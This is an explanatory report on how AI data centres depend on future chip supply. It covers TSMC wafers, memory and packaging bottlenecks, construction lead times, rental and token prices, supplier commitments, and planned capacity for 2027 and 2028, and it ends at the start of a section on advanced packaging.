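# How AI data centres depend on future chip supply, and what a stall in that supply would do to compute prices

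## What are AI chips, data centres and compute prices?

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that do the arithmetic artificial intelligence models run on, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common. Google has its own design, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium. Companies install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. The chips there do training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. The industry calls this work compute and usually prices it per chip per hour.

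Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 110 per cent more than a year before. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Much of that money goes into data centres whose chips have not been made yet. The price of compute therefore depends partly on what a handful of factories will produce in the next few years, and on what buyers expect them to produce.

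### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia designs the B300, a chip that went into many new data centres in 2026, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures it. TSMC prints the circuits of many processors onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer up. Wafers from the newest manufacturing generations, such as TSMC's N3 and N2, are called leading-edge wafers. The B300 comes from a slightly older generation, but its successor, Rubin, which Nvidia has begun to ship, uses N3.

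A processor this fast would sit idle without equally fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) achieves this speed by stacking memory chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as Nvidia's older H200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025.

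The processor and memory must then be joined into one working part. TSMC does this through advanced packaging, setting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC calls this process CoWoS. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the supply chain, puts the company's share of the world's advanced packaging at about 90 per cent. Earlier in the chain, ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print leading-edge circuits.

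A shortage at any one step holds up finished chips, even when the other parts are plentiful. Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the tightest, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected it to stay tight through 2027. Wafers were less of a constraint, because the four big American chip designers used only about 11 per cent of leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025 and could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs.

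After packaging, the chips go to contractors for assembly and testing. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that do this for its products. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers, and the servers into racks, cabinets that now work almost as single computers. One common design holds 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), puts the cost of such a rack in working order at about $4.5 million, or $62,500 per GPU. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for the rack itself, and the rest pays for land, building, power supply and cooling. These often have to be arranged before the rack. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has described land, power and the building shell as "often two to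 three years out", SiliconANGLE reported.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, own most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of the balance between the two groups. In the quarter to July 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to CIO Dive, and a mixed group of neoclouds, industrial firms and other businesses accounted for $40 billion. These figures understate the hyperscalers' share because they exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

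Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly rent their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use part of their parent companies' chips. OpenAI's capacity, measured by its electricity supply, grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. The five best-equipped labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers and jobs such as choosing what appears in a social media feed.

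AI companies often rent computing capacity from their competitors. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. In 2026 it also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that its rival xAI had built for itself, and part of a second site. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents capacity to Google as well as Anthropic. Meta owns roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute and still rents more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

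Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract for a neocloud's data centre and resells the capacity to a lab. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes this arrangement in a market report from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps to arrange rentals. The neocloud can borrow cheaply because its lenders are relying on the hyperscaler's credit, and the hyperscaler keeps a share of the revenue. One chip can therefore have a separate owner, guarantor and user, and the user's protection in a shortage depends on the length and wording of its contract.

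### Four prices

News that compute prices have risen or fallen may refer to any of four prices, which can move at different times and even in opposite directions.

The purchase price is what a buyer pays for a chip, new or used. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 per cent in the quarter to October 2026, so its products cost around 25 cents to make for each dollar of sales. Most of the price reflects what buyers will pay, which depends on what they expect the chip to earn over several years. Current costs also affect purchase prices. In early 2026, as memory prices soared, server makers raised AI server prices by more than the rise in component costs. SemiAnalysis found that some operators then delayed or dropped their plans, which left less capacity to rent.

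Short-term rental covers capacity by the hour and contracts of under three months. It responds to current events, though not always through prices. A provider of on-demand capacity, which customers can start and stop at will, usually posts a fixed price and rarely changes it. When demand rises, more of the provider's chips are rented at the same price. The provider raises the price, in one jump, only when all the chips are in use and look likely to stay in use at the higher rate. The share of on-demand chips in use is therefore a better daily gauge of demand than their price. Spot capacity has a floating price, and the provider can usually take the machine back at short notice. In early 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot use of a B200, a close relative of the B300.

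Most rental business, by value, is done under longer contracts at privately negotiated prices. Mid-length contracts run from three months to about three years. SemiAnalysis believes one-year deals react fastest to a tightening market, because they attract both ordinary business customers and overflow demand from large buyers. The firm's index for a one-year rental of an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, was $2.35 an hour in March 2026. The longest contracts are offtake agreements, under which a lab takes a data centre's whole capacity for four or five years. They often cover 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of the newest GPUs at the time.

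The longer a rental contract, the more its price depends on expected future rates. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour today, and everyone expects the rate to fall to $2 next year and $1 the year after as better chips arrive. A three-year contract should then cost about $2 an hour, ignoring interest. If news that the better chips will be late changes the expected rates to $3, $2.50 and $2, the fair contract price rises 25 per cent to $2.50, even though today's rate and the number of chips in use haven't changed.

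Posted prices are also much higher than contract prices. Carpinelli and colleagues collected quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a rack of 72 GPUs, or about $10.50 to $16 per GPU-hour. At those rents, a fully used rack pays for itself in about a year. Yet SemiAnalysis reports that neoclouds typically earn an annual return in the teens on long offtake agreements. If the same $4.5 million rack earned 15 per cent a year from five equal payments, with running costs of $0.2 million a year and no resale value, the rent would be only about $2.45 per GPU-hour, and the owner would take more than three years to recover its money. The Bank of Italy economists think published hourly prices help in judging supply and demand, but SemiAnalysis objects that these prices often change only after the contract market has moved. SemiAnalysis sells price data and so has an interest in the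 argument, but the quoted rents are more than four times the rent calculated here, which suggests that posted rates are a poor guide to what large customers pay.

The fourth price is for AI output. Labs charge software developers and businesses per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and sell subscriptions to everyone else. SemiAnalysis was paying about $5 per million tokens on average in early 2026. Chip rental is a large part of a lab's costs, but token prices don't closely follow rents, because engineers keep finding ways to get more tokens out of the same chip. Suppose a chip rents for $2.40 an hour and produces a million tokens in that time. If better software doubles its output while the rent rises by half, to $3.60, the rental cost per million tokens falls from $2.40 to $1.80. A fall in token prices therefore doesn't prove that chips are plentiful. Token prices depend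 mostly on present costs and competition between labs, and expectations affect them through the long contracts that fix those costs in advance.

### Stock, deliveries and the three sizes of stall

All four prices depend on the quantity of chips, both the installed stock (all the AI chips in use at a given time) and the deliveries that add to it each year. Since chips differ in power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by comparing how many 8-bit operations per second each chip can perform, on paper, with the figure for an H100. By this measure, a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

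By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million were probably running, assuming installation takes three months, as Epoch AI does in its main estimate. The total sold had tripled during the year, so roughly 13 million of the 20 million were new. If deliveries had then stalled at 13 million a year, the total would still have grown by about 65 per cent in 2026 and 40 per cent in 2027, before subtracting chips that wore out.

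A stall in chip supply can mean slower growth, where deliveries keep rising but by less than planned; flat deliveries, where they hold at their current level; or a halt, where they stop entirely. To see how much these differ, suppose that deliveries of identical chips have doubled each year, from 10,000 to 20,000 to 40,000, that buyers plan on further doubling, and that every chip works for exactly five years.

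| Chips in use at year's end (thousands) | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned: deliveries double | 70 | 150 | 310 | 620 | 1,240 |
| Slower growth: deliveries rise by half | 70 | 130 | 220 | 345 | 528 |
| Flat deliveries: 40 a year | 70 | 110 | 150 | 180 | 200 |
| Halt: no deliveries | 70 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 40 |

If deliveries stay flat, the stock grows until it equals five years of deliveries, which here is 200,000 chips. Nobody has less compute than before, but anyone who planned on 310,000 chips in year 5 will have less than half that number, and may already have signed contracts for buildings to house the rest. If deliveries stop, the stock holds steady for two years, until the oldest chips begin to fail, and by year 8 none are left.

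AI chips improve, so the same number of new chips, or the same budget, provides more computing power each year. The computing power that a given sum buys has historically grown by about 30 per cent a year. "Flat" supply is therefore strictest when it means flat computing power. Chips also don't fail on a fixed schedule. Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years, but owners often retire a chip long before it breaks because a newer one does the work more cheaply. In a halt, there would be no newer chips to give owners that reason. Higher rents already keep old chips in use. SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026 some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

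## Why are data centres and training runs planned around chips that do not yet exist?

A large data centre takes longer to arrange than its chips take to make. A lab that wants to begin a big training run in early 2028 has to choose a site and secure its electricity long before TSMC starts work on the processors.

### Counting back from February 2028

A training run due to begin on 1 February 2028 needs its servers by the start of November 2027 if installation takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes. The building must already have power and cooling when they arrive.

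Power takes the longest to secure. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a survey of 42 companies' disclosures by the filing-data vendor SEC-API.io, reports a median of 61 months between requesting a grid connection and starting to operate. At that pace, the builder should have made its request by October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to start operating in November 2027. It is unclear from the survey whether the median refers to power plants or to large customers such as data centres, so it is only a rough guide. Some builders avoid the queue by burning gas on site. But by July 2026 GE Vernova, a large maker of gas turbines, had sold most of its output through 2030 and was selling slots for 2031.

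Order backlogs give a rough idea of other waits. Dell had $51.3 billion of unfilled AI server orders in mid-2026 and had sold $16.1 billion of AI servers in its latest quarter. If Dell filled its orders in turn at that pace, a new customer would wait nearly ten months. Vertiv, which makes cooling and power equipment, last published its backlog at the end of 2025, when it was $15.0 billion, or about 14 months of sales at the mid-2026 rate.

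Nvidia's inventory gives a rough estimate of how long packaging, assembly and testing take. Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory in July 2026, and the goods it sold that quarter had cost it $24.1 billion, so a typical part stayed on its books for about four months. The normal time may be shorter, because Nvidia was stocking up for the launch of Rubin.

The table adds Huang's estimate for land, power and building shell, and round-number assumptions for transformers and wafers.

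| Step | Time before servers arrive | Latest date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a grid connection | 61 months | October 2022 | Reported median |
| Or order gas turbines | New orders arrive in 2031 | Too late | GE Vernova's order book |
| Secure land, power and shell | 2 to 3 years | November 2024 to November 2025 | Huang's estimate |
| Order large transformers | 2 years | November 2025 | Assumed |
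| Order cooling equipment | 14 months | September 2026 | Vertiv's backlog |
| Order servers | 10 months | January 2027 | Dell's backlog |
| Start the wafers | 8 months | March 2027 | 4 months assumed, plus packaging |
| Start packaging and assembly | 4 months | July 2027 | Nvidia's inventory |
| Begin installation | None | November 2027 | Epoch AI's assumption |

These are the latest possible dates, because they leave no time for installing the equipment or fixing mistakes. On this schedule, the lab commits to a site between 27 and 39 months before the run, but to servers only 13 months before. When the lab orders the servers, TSMC won't start the wafers for another two months.

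A builder that started from nothing in late 2026 would miss the date unless it took over a site where power was already secured. Several landlords in the survey, including TeraWulf, Cipher Mining and IREN, began as bitcoin miners and had grid connections for that business. Anthropic has leased 401 megawatts from TeraWulf for 20 years at a total cost of about $19 billion.

Nvidia can't wait for its customers' orders either. By July 2026 it had committed $87 billion to suppliers for the fiscal year to January 2028, when it would ship the chips for this run, and $88 billion for the year after. Work on new factory capacity has to start even earlier. In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the small circuit boards that chips sit on. Kinsus expects to begin production in the second half of 2027, but it is aiming to reach the full extra capacity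 in the third quarter of 2028, which is too late for this run.

### What a gigawatt costs, and what waiting costs

SemiAnalysis's figure of 24,000 GPUs for 50 megawatts implies about 480,000 GPUs per gigawatt. Bank of Italy economists calculated a cost of $62,500 per GPU, so a working one-gigawatt data centre costs $30 billion, including about $10 billion for everything except the racks. TeraWulf's building costs of $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, or $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt, are close to that $10 billion.

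Later chips will cost more per gigawatt. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* gives revenue per gigawatt of about $18 billion for Hopper (the H100's generation), $25 billion for Blackwell (the B300's) and $40 billion for Rubin. It doesn't specify whose revenue this is, but it seems to mean Nvidia's sales, because the Rubin figure is close to Nvidia's own estimate for a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio. In its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, Nvidia estimates that the campus could hold about 1.5 million of its GPUs at a time and that each generation could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt for its products alone.

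| Cost per gigawatt | Chips of 2026 | Chips due from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Land, building, power supply and cooling | About $10 billion | $8–10 billion |
| Chips, servers and networking | About $20 billion | $35–47 billion |
| Total | About $30 billion | $43–57 billion |

The building's share of the total therefore falls from a third to between 15 and 22 per cent, and it becomes more costly to have chips without a building to put them in.

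Suppose a one-gigawatt site has a $10 billion building and $40 billion of equipment. Its owner borrows at 8 per cent and writes off the building over 20 years and the equipment over five. (Cipher has borrowed at 6 per cent, while CoreWeave was recently paying 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate.) An empty building would cost $0.8 billion a year in interest and $0.5 billion in lost value, or about $110 million a month. Idle equipment would cost $3.2 billion a year in interest and $8 billion in lost value, or about $930 million a month.

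Because these costs are so uneven, builders should start early. Suppose the chips will arrive on a fixed date and construction takes between 24 and 36 months, with every length equally likely. Starting a month earlier costs $110 million if the building would have been ready anyway, and saves $930 million if it would have been late. The builder should move the start date earlier until the chance of being late falls to about 11 per cent. That means starting nearly 35 months before the chips arrive, although construction takes 30 months on average.

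The result depends partly on how fast idle chips lose value. Many old chips held their rental value in early 2026, and if new ones did the same, they would lose little value in storage. Interest alone would still cost about $270 million a month for the equipment and $67 million for the building, so the builder should still start almost 34 months ahead. Lost rent strengthens the case for starting early, because income is postponed only if the building is late.

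Tenants face a similar choice. Anthropic's lease with TeraWulf costs about $2.37 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, a gigawatt of empty data centre space would cost its tenant about $200 million a month, less than a quarter of the cost of idle equipment. Amazon, which has a much stronger credit rating, pays about half as much per megawatt, so it can afford to wait even longer.

Chips are sometimes ready before the data centres that will house them. Supermicro blamed disappointing sales in mid-2026 on customers' delays with power, cooling and networking. Nvidia also warns investors that customers may postpone purchases because they have nowhere to put the equipment. A customer that can postpone delivery shifts some of the cost of the delay to the seller.

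### Contracts for future computing

A builder that starts three years early has to convince its lenders that the chips and the customers will come. Offtake agreements secure the customers. IREN's contract with Microsoft, for example, covers 200 megawatts over five years for $9.7 billion. Microsoft pays 20 per cent of that, nearly $2 billion, in advance.

Hyperscalers also sign leases on buildings that aren't ready. In mid-2026, Microsoft had signed $329 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $93 billion, and Meta had signed $279 billion. Neoclouds have sold far more capacity than they run. CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts and was operating 1.5.

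Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it. Suppliers of memory and storage want similar commitments before they invest in factories. SanDisk, which makes flash memory, has contracts with eight customers worth at least $93.9 billion at the lowest prices the contracts allow.

When some neoclouds install Nvidia's chips, Nvidia also promises to buy computing time from them, usually for six years. If a neocloud finds a better-paying customer, it can sell the time to that customer instead, and Nvidia then owes less. These promises totalled $36 billion in July 2026. They give the neocloud a minimum income to show its lenders, but they also make some of the demand for Nvidia's chips depend on Nvidia's own promise to pay for their use.

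Prepayments are common in parts of the chain. Marvell, another chip designer, has paid $870 million in deposits to reserve wafers and substrates, and $1 billion in prepayments. Its quarterly revenue is $2.4 billion. Nvidia's customers pay less in advance. Nvidia took $15.6 billion in advances in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, about 9 per cent of its revenue. Most customers pay shortly after delivery, and some large ones have between 90 days and a year to pay.

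These contracts can reach years ahead. In August 2026, for example, Nvidia agreed to support OpenAI's 20-year leases on SB Energy's 4.25-gigawatt Ohio campus. SB Energy expects to finish the first of nine phases between February 2028 and January 2029. Because OpenAI doesn't yet have a satisfactory credit rating, Nvidia guarantees part of its rent and power payments, up to $105 billion in total. In return, the campus will hold only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions.

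Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for that phase begins, and it shrinks as OpenAI pays. If equipment lasts five years, the leases will span about four sets of chips. OpenAI has therefore tied the site to a supplier whose future products it mostly can't assess yet. Nvidia's figure of $150 billion to $200 billion per generation is an estimate of possible sales, not an order.

### Nvidia's $390 billion and Anthropic's $895 billion

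Nvidia's supply commitments, which are its promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity in future, rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the quarter to January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). They have since quadrupled, according to the latest figure in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Revenue that quarter | Commitments divided by revenue |
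|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $68.1 billion | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

The $279 billion was mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities, for both current and future designs. Nvidia expected to pay $92 billion of it by January 2027, $87 billion in the next fiscal year, $88 billion in the one after, and only $12 billion later. Nvidia has also been paying for new capacity in other parts of the supply chain. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six suppliers for substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts through 2028.

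These totals can mislead as a measure of future chip supply. Contract prices for DRAM, the basic memory used to make HBM, roughly tripled in the first half of 2026. HBM has its own contracts and rose less, but some of the increase in Nvidia's commitments must reflect higher prices rather than more parts. Some of the agreements also let Nvidia cancel, reschedule or adjust its purchases before it places firm orders, though it may have to pay to do so. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* overstates how firm the commitments are by describing the whole $279 billion as binding.

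The $390 billion of commitments would cover a little less than two years of production at the sales Nvidia expects in the fiscal year to January 2028. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that the company expects revenue to grow by 75 per cent that year. Given its results so far and its forecast for the current quarter, that implies revenue of about $740 billion. If Nvidia keeps 72 cents of each dollar as gross profit, making those products will cost it about $210 billion. Two years is a long time to commit ahead, but much less extreme than a comparison with one quarter's revenue suggests.

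Some press reports give larger totals because they include promises to customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* uses a figure that matches the sum of the supply, cloud service, lease, investment and guarantee amounts Nvidia disclosed in August. Guarantees made up only $108.5 billion of that sum.

In a securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to computing through 2030, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*. Nvidia's commitments are for parts and factory capacity, which come earlier in the supply chain. Labs mostly buy finished computing, at prices that include the costs and profits of everyone who supplied it.

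Adding the two kinds of figure would count the same machines more than once. For example, a rack might cost $3 million, or $4.5 million with its share of the building. A lab that rents it for five years at the rate calculated earlier, about $2.45 per GPU-hour, commits to paying about $7.7 million. The cloud company orders the rack for $3 million, and Nvidia orders perhaps $0.7 million of parts. These commitments total about $11.4 million for one rack.

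### How labs schedule training runs

The total computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's maximum speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the time they run. If 100,000 chips can each do 5 quadrillion operations a second and achieve 35 per cent of that speed for 100 days, they perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

Labs have planned for the computing used in training to grow very fast. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that computing for the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold growth, a run in two years' time will need 16 times as much computing as one today. If chips keep improving at their usual 30 per cent a year, the same money will buy 1.69 times as much computing by then, so the lab will need about 9.5 times the budget. Without that improvement, that larger budget would buy only 59 per cent of the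 planned computing, and the lab would have to shrink the run or extend a planned 100-day run to 169 days.

Growth this fast needs an increasing share of the world's chips. If the total computing power sold kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, while the largest training run grew fourfold a year, the run's share of all computing would rise by 78 per cent in two years. A lab can sustain this for a while by moving chips from other work or outbidding other users, but eventually its runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips.

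The type of chip matters as well as the number. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. A model with 5 trillion parameters therefore needs 80 terabytes, before counting intermediate results. A rack of 72 B300 chips has about 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so one copy of the model in training needs at least four racks.

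To run the finished model for users, a lab might store each parameter in one byte. The model would then take up 5 terabytes and fit in one rack, with plenty of room for users' conversations. It would have to be spread across five older servers with eight H200s each. Data moves much more slowly between servers than within a rack, so the model would probably answer more slowly and cost more to run on the older servers. A lab that expects to have the racks can therefore choose a larger model than one that expects to use the older servers. If the racks are late, the lab may have to redesign the model or accept slower and more expensive answers.

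Labs and chip designers also plan together. Nvidia is working with Anthropic to fit its future chips to Anthropic's workloads, according to the company announcement in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Such work can give a lab better chips, but it also ties the lab's plans more closely to one supplier's schedule.

The lab must then divide its chips between training and serving users. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* attributes the growth in demand mainly to serving, and quotes Huang's remark that "compute is revenue". Huang had an interest in saying so because he was selling the chips, but serving does bring in money immediately, while training brings it in later, if at all. A lab that runs short of chips therefore has a reason to cut training before serving.

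Suppose a lab has a million chips and uses 600,000 to serve users and 400,000 for training and experiments. It expects to have 2 million in a year, when it will need 1.2 million for users, leaving 800,000 for training. If it has only 1.5 million and still serves everyone, it will have 300,000 for training. A shortfall of a quarter in total chips would therefore cut the number available for training by more than 60 per cent, to fewer than the lab uses today. The lab could free some chips by limiting use, raising prices or making its software more efficient, but a big training run would still be the part of the plan most exposed to late deliveries.

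### Do buyers order more than they need?

All this assumes that orders reflect real plans, but buyers have a reason to exaggerate in a shortage. Suppose customers need 100 chips and the supplier has 70, which it shares out in proportion to orders. Each customer gets 70 per cent of what it asks for, so customers raise their orders to a total of 143 in the hope of receiving 100. The supplier can now fill only 49 per cent of orders, and customers raise them again, to 204. The real shortage is still 30 chips, but unfilled orders come to 134. When supply reaches 100, customers cancel their orders for the other 104.

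Conditions in 2026 encouraged buyers to place extra orders. The trade news site Manufacturing Dive reports that Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were competing for chips and making customers wait longer, and that Nvidia expected demand to exceed supply until at least early 2028. Because most of Nvidia's customers pay after delivery, an extra order may tie up little cash. Offtake agreements and take-or-pay contracts are much more expensive to duplicate. A company that signed two contracts like Microsoft's with IREN would pay almost $4 billion in advance and owe $19.4 billion in total.

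A Modest amount of double-ordering could account for the entire chip shortage that Nvidia expects. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast 70 per cent growth for its next fiscal year, and Huang described this as what it could supply, against demand growth of roughly 100 per cent. For every 200 chips that customers wanted, Nvidia therefore expected to deliver 170. It has since raised its forecast to 75 per cent, which makes that 175. If demand has stayed the same and one order in eight is a duplicate, customers really want only 175 of those 200 chips, which Nvidia expects to be able to supply.

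Double-ordering should leave several traces:

| Measure | What double-ordering would do | Evidence from mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and shipments | Orders run far ahead, then customers cancel | Broadcom booked over $30 billion of AI chips in a quarter and shipped $10.8 billion |
| Use of installed chips | Falls as surplus chips arrive | Oracle's GPUs were 97.5 per cent in use |
| Rents | Fall as owners offer spare chips | One-year H100 contracts were about 38 per cent above their low of October 2025 |
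| Charges for excess purchases | Rise as sellers find they have bought too much | Nvidia's were $0.2 billion in a quarter, under 1 per cent of its product costs |

The first measure is consistent with both double-ordering and real demand from customers who plan years ahead. The other three are evidence against a surplus of delivered chips. They are weak evidence about orders for 2027 and 2028, because a duplicate order creates no idle chips until the supplier delivers them, and the customer may cancel first. Cancellations and postponed deliveries would be the clearest early signs of double-ordering, particularly if they increased as waiting times fell.

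Chip designers can over-order even if none of their customers do. In mid-2026 Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, had purchase commitments of $128 billion, and AMD had $30 billion, on top of Nvidia's $279 billion. All three sell to many of the same hyperscalers and labs. If a customer hasn't decided between two designs, both designers may reserve memory for the same order. Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's purchases also keep capacity from rivals, which may be another reason Nvidia reserves so much. The site also reports that Huang had begun to question whether the strategy could last.

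Duplication looks even more likely among the sites, because developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing where to build. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* cites a second-hand figure from the electrical-equipment maker Eaton of about 307 gigawatts of American data centres under negotiation. Building them all would take roughly 15 years at the 2025 rate, up from 12 years three months earlier. Builders can't have planned to finish all of these in the next few years.

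Some genuine plans may also fail for lack of money. Neoclouds had $45 billion to $50 billion of cash and available credit, against $165 billion to $175 billion of construction under contract. A neocloud that fails to raise the rest will cancel its chip orders, even if it has a customer for every chip.

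## How much chip supply is planned for 2027 and 2028, and how firm are the plans?

Most of the AI chips that reach data centres in 2027 will come from factories that are already running or nearly finished. Much of the capacity due in 2028 is still under construction, and its owners can slow the work if orders weaken.

### Leading-edge wafers

In July 2026, TSMC raised that year's budget for factories and equipment from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It planned to spend 70 to 80 per cent of the money on its most advanced manufacturing and 10 to 20 per cent on packaging, testing and a few smaller items. In October it kept the budget but raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40 per cent to 44 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%,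 leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

Sales growth is a poor guide to how many more wafers TSMC can make. The company said in October that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), a Korean report on its results. If capacity grew by 7 per cent in 2026, sales per unit of capacity rose by about 35 per cent, because TSMC used its factories more fully and sold more of its expensive wafers. Leading-edge capacity should grow faster than the total, since TSMC plans to put most of its expansion there. It expects capacity for N2, its newest generation, to more than double in 2027.

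N3 matters more for AI chips in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's recent TPUs all use it, and they arrived within about a year of each other. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026), estimated that AI would take just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. The estimate includes the conventional processors and networking chips in AI servers. Epoch AI's much lower figure of 11 per cent covered all leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, before most AI chips had moved to N3.

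If N3 output didn't grow, the rise in AI's share from 60 to 86 per cent would still give AI 43 per cent more wafers in 2027. With 20 per cent more output, AI would get 72 per cent more. Once AI has taken over the phone makers' share, only 14 per cent of N3 output would be left for other products. Switching all of that to AI would raise its supply by about a sixth, so any larger increase in 2028 has to come from new factories or from N2.

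The same report implies that N3 output is at least roughly 1.1 million wafers a year, or about 90,000 a month. Smartphones alone were due to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and smartphones and conventional processors together took about 40 per cent of output.

TSMC had run out of clean-room space for N3, so it has to finish a new building before it can add more machines. Clean rooms are the large, nearly dust-free halls where chip-making machines stand. Chiam and colleagues trace the shortage to TSMC's earlier caution. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's annual capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years. Meanwhile, TSMC has been converting N5 machines to N3 and moving some production steps to other factories, which they expected to push N3 output above the lines' nominal capacity in the second half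 of 2026.

TSMC gave dates for four new N3 factories on its October call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, in Chinese). The last column below adds eight months for the time from starting a wafer to delivering a server, as in the previous section's schedule.

| N3 factory | Volume production begins (TSMC) | First servers could arrive (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | September 2027 to February 2028 |
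| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 | March to May 2028 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 | September 2028 to February 2029 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 | September 2028 to August 2029 |

If TSMC's dates refer to the first finished wafers, servers could arrive about four months sooner. Even so, only the first Tainan factory could add much to 2027 supply, and a new factory usually takes several more quarters to reach full output. The Arizona building is complete, and TSMC is installing machines there slightly ahead of schedule, so that part of the 2028 supply is fairly firm. The two factories due in 2028 will mostly supply chips for 2029.

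Later projects are less certain. TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. When analysts asked for a timetable, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it would depend on the market. TSMC hasn't given a budget for 2027 either. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected $75 billion on average, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. Most of that spending would not lead to wafer production until 2028 or later.

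### Advanced packaging

The available figures for TSMC's CoWoS capacity come from banks and the trade press. They look inconsistent mainly because they refer to different dates and analysts kept raising them.

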